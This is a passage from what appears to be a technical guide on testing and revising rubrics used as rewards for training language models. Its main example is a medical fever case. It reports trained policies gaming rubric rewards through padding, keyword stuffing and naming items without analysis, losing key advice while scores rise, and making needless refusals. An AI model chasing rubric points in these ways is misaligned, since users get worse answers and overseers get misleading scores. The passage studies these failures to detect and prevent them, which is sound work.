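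Good answers are also useful for testing a rubric. For *MOREBENCH*, six philosophers wrote weak, middling and strong reasoning for 30 dilemmas, each time arguing for a randomly assigned conclusion. The rubric scores separated the three levels. Five other experts then wrote strong reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of strong answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, and *MOREBENCH* concludes that the rubrics don't favor either side.

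That inference goes too far. Because the first group's conclusions were random, a rubric that favors one side would help the first group on some dilemmas and the second group on others, and the averages would still be nearly equal. A better test would be to measure the size of the gap between the groups on each dilemma and average those sizes.

### Editing ordinary answers

Stress answers are extreme, but a policy usually changes its answers in small steps. The second check is therefore to make one small change to an ordinary answer and record how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such a test on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change in reward, on a 100-point scale, for the weighted sum, the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups, and ProRubric, which also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses.

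| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase is a control that changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so ideally the reward would stay the same. The reward rose by about one point, so other changes of that size could come from rewording alone. Under the weighted sum, the needless test therefore did not lower the reward, and deleting the key advice lowered it too little to distinguish from the effect of rewording. Naming an item raised the reward far more than the paraphrase did. A policy could delete its most important recommendation,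 name one more item and probably gain about six points overall.

In the fever rubric, by contrast, deleting urgent care from a complete answer halves the score. The medical rubrics in the test are much longer, so each criterion controls only a few percent of the score. The small loss under ProRubric is more surprising, since an answer missing one item should lose the credit for a whole group. A likely reason is that the untrained model's answers already failed many groups, so deleting an item from those groups couldn't lower the score further. The test is therefore worth repeating on strong answers.

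An expert can also use these edits to test a fix to the rubric. When the researchers added the general criterion about directness and scope that had raised appropriateness in training, the gain from naming an item fell from 7.3 to 3.0 points. The needless test now lowered the score by 4.6 points, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.5. The new criterion discourages padding but doesn't discourage leaving out the main recommendation.

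A physician can find the largest problems with fewer than 300 cases. The 95% interval for the gain from naming an item ran from 5.9 to 8.7 points. With 30 similar cases, the interval would be about three times as wide, or roughly 7 points plus or minus 4. That would be enough to detect this gain, but not one of 2 points.

#### Differences between domains

The researchers repeated two of the edits on 300 training prompts in each of four domains. One edit named an item without analyzing it, and the other added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. The last column shows how training on the weighted sum later changed appropriateness, measured here with the same four general criteria in every domain.

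| Domain | Name an item | Add unrequested material | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Many medical criteria can be met by just mentioning an item, so naming one left the reward unchanged in only 37 of the 300 cases. The science criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 cases.

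The edit results correctly identified medicine as the domain most at risk. They gave no indication that writing would improve, since unrequested material raised the writing reward almost as much as the medical reward. The test measures what the reward encourages, but whether the result is bad also depends on the task. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric, because the science rubrics also had fewer criteria than the others and included negative weights.

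### Varying the weights

The third check is to vary the weights within the range that experts would defend and see whether the ranking of the answers changes. This takes almost no work because the verdicts stay the same and only the sums have to be recalculated. Statisticians who build country rankings from weighted indicators commonly run the same check.

R1 and R2 tie in the fever rubric when urgent care is worth 10 points. R2 wins by one point if the physician lowers that value to 9, and R1 wins by one if the physician raises it to 11. In the group of five answers, lowering it to 9 has a small effect, with R1's advantage falling from 0.68 to 0.63 and R2's rising from 0.68 to 0.76. The effect is much larger in a group where half the answers are like R1 and half are like R2. With a tie, every advantage in that group is zero and the policy learns nothing. With a one-point difference, GRPO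 divides by a tiny standard deviation and the advantages become +1 and −1, so at 9 points training would discourage sending the baby to urgent care at full strength.

A one-point difference is well within reasonable disagreement, since the *PRBench* severity levels allow 8 to 10 points for urgent care. The next table covers every combination of whole-number points that keeps each fever criterion, including the two faults, within its severity level.

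| Comparison | First answer ahead | Tie | Second answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (urgent care only) and R2 (everything else) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| R1 and R3 (everything, plus aspirin) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| R2 and R3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| R5 (empty) and R4 (fluids, aspirin and a blind dose) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The severity levels determine the bottom of the ranking but not the order of the top three answers. If the physician is certain that R1 should beat R2, the rubric needs a gate for urgent care rather than different point values within these levels. If two physicians would rank the answers differently, the result depends on which of them wrote the rubric, so they should discuss the case before anyone trains on it.

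The same recalculation works for a whole benchmark. If two models change places under many defensible sets of weights, the benchmark hasn't shown that one is better. The pairwise-comparison study in the discussion of point values came close to this analysis. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only the weights, but it measured agreement with preferred answers rather than how models ranked.

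### Judge errors on the heaviest items

One wrong verdict changes a positive-sum score by the criterion's weight divided by the total positive points. In the fever rubric, that change is 0.50 for urgent care and 0.10 for explaining how to take a temperature. If the judge makes independent mistakes equally often on all six criteria, each criterion's share of the noise variance is proportional to its squared weight. Urgent care accounts for 46% of this variance and aspirin for 29%, so a physician with time to check only two criteria can check the sources of three quarters of it.

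Edited answers suit this check because the expert already knows the correct verdicts. To test the aspirin penalty, the physician can take clean answers and insert the recommendation in different wordings, including "acetylsalicylic acid". The clean set should include answers that warn against aspirin, since an unreliable judge may penalize any mention of it.

If the judge makes no mistakes on 60 clean answers, its true error rate could still be about 5%. It takes about 300 clean answers without a mistake to show that the rate is probably below 1%.

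A judge's overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter. In *Autorubric*, two judges graded the same research reports and disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that asked for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those that asked for lists or depth. Both judges ranked Gemini's research system above OpenAI's, but the gap was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.692 against 0.620) and not with Gemini 3 Flash (0.810 against 0.771). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched physicians' agreement with one another on emergency referrals, but fell well short of it on whether an answer had the right level of detail (0.45 against 0.57).

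Because a judge's accuracy can be uneven, *MOREBENCH* chooses its judge by the worst result across categories, which are three answering models and two kinds of dilemma. GPT-OSS-120B scored 76.3 on this measure and GPT-5 scored 77.5, but GPT-5 cost about 80 times as much, so the designers chose GPT-OSS-120B. An expert could use the same rule with must-have items, optional items and penalties as the categories.

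### What to track during training

A policy can earn a higher average reward while getting worse at what matters most. The next table uses invented rates for the fever prompt and assumes that no answer gives a blind dose.

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care | 60% | 50% |
| Each of the three optional items | 40% | 75% |
| Recommends aspirin | 2% | 4% |
| Average score | 0.49 | 0.61 |

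The last row alone would suggest that training was going well, so developers should plot the three kinds of items separately. For each must-have item, they should also record how many groups contain both answers that meet it and answers that miss it, because the item affects the GRPO update only in those groups. They should plot answer length on the same chart. If length keeps rising while the must-have rate stays flat, the policy is probably gaining points from optional items.

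None of these figures can reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, so developers also need criteria that are never used in the reward, preferably applied by a judge from a different model family. In the medical runs with a weighted sum, scores on the physicians' held-out criteria fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but by only 8.2 when the judge was related to the training judge. The share of criteria that the related judge accepted and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterwards, and developers can use this kind of growing disagreement as a warning.

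Asking a judge which answer it prefers overall is less reliable, because that preference can hide a decline in quality that the same judge detects when it checks for it separately. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90.3% of the pairs it decided, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2%. Yet when DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked for repetition and unhelpful material as a separate criterion, the trained answers it had preferred almost never passed, while 35% to 42% of the untrained ones did.

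These checks have to start early, because most of the fall in medical appropriateness under the weighted sum happened within the first 50 of 300 training steps. A team that first checked at the end would have missed the best time to stop.

### Revising the rubric as failures appear

Some systems revise the rubric automatically while the policy trains. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria to human-written rubrics. At each step, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with their own weights. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria per prompt, which count alongside the original ones in that step's reward.

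They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science questions with expert rubrics and, separately, on general requests. On the science test set, the score was 33.6 before training, 39.2 with the fixed rubrics and 41.5 with the added criteria. On general requests, the three scores were 55.4, 61.0 and 63.2. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% with fixed rubrics to 55.0% with the added criteria. After correcting for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the uncorrected gain.

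They also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum and the rubric contains only some of its criteria. If $g_U$ is the average training update under the true reward and $g_R$ the update under the rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sum_{j\ \text{missing}} |w_j| .$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters $\theta$. The sum is the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding one of them to the rubric lowers the upper bound on the error. The argument doesn't cover new criteria that are wrong. It also assumes a weighted sum of criteria, which is not how a physician thinks about urgent care.

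The method can also miss criteria, because each new one has to be based on something in one of the two answers. If the rubric omits sending the baby to urgent care and neither answer recommends it, the comparison can't add it. The new criteria also have only positive weights, so the rubric handles a fault by giving points for avoiding it, and an empty answer may earn those points. When FORK tried a similar approach, adding criteria didn't stop padding.

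*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises existing criteria and weights as well as adding new ones. One language model writes a report on each answer, noting any sign that the policy is raising its score without improving. Another summarizes the reports for the whole batch, searches a record of earlier summaries and rubric changes, and edits the rubric. It can add, reword, delete, merge, split or reweight criteria. This takes about 2.7 million tokens per step but lengthens training by only about 5%, because it runs in parallel.

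With a separate rubric for each prompt, the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.0 on HealthBench, compared with 33.0 for the best competing method. The more informative comparison uses one shared rubric per domain and varies only how that rubric changes.

| Rubric during training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rubric, never changed | 33.7 | 38.9 | 57.1 |
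| Revised without the record | 33.9 | 39.1 | 57.4 |
| Revised with the record | 35.5 | 41.2 | 60.3 |
| Final rubric from a revised run, frozen from the start | 35.5 | 40.9 | 59.9 |

Nearly all the benefit came from having a better rubric rather than from changing it during training. Experts could therefore let the system revise a rubric in a trial run, review the result, freeze it and train a new policy. This requires a second training run but lets a person check the automatic edits before they affect the final reward. The comparison changed criteria and weights together, so it doesn't show how much the new weights contributed.

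In the system's records, 52.5% of the revisions in the first 80 of 400 steps mainly corrected bad behavior, compared with 8.8% in the last 80. The most common problems were padding, superficial formatting and needless refusals, which may be worth looking for in a trial run. Padding declined steadily, but keyword stuffing became rarer and then returned, so one clean check doesn't prove that a problem is gone for good.

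#### Scores from a changing rubric

Changing a rubric during training makes the reward hard to interpret. If someone adds a 5-point criterion about warning signs to the fever rubric halfway through training, R1 drops from 10/20 to 10/25, or from 0.50 to 0.40, although the answer is the same. The policy update still works if the judge grades every answer in a group with the same version of the rubric. But the reward curve combines changes in the policy with changes in the rubric, so if a training system deliberately makes the rubric stricter over time, the curve could stay flat while the policy improves.

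Rezaei and colleagues avoid this by evaluating with a fixed set of human-written criteria that excludes the added ones, and Wu and colleagues compare policies on external benchmarks. Developers can also save a sample of answers at every revision and grade it with both the old and new rubrics. If the same answers score 0.62 with the old rubric and 0.55 with the new one, the change in rubric caused the 0.07 drop.

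Must-have items and serious penalties need protection from automatic editing. Once every answer sends the baby to urgent care, criterion A no longer distinguishes between answers, and an automatic editor might delete it as useless. The reward would then no longer discourage the policy from dropping that advice, and a chart based on the current rubric wouldn't show it if the policy did.
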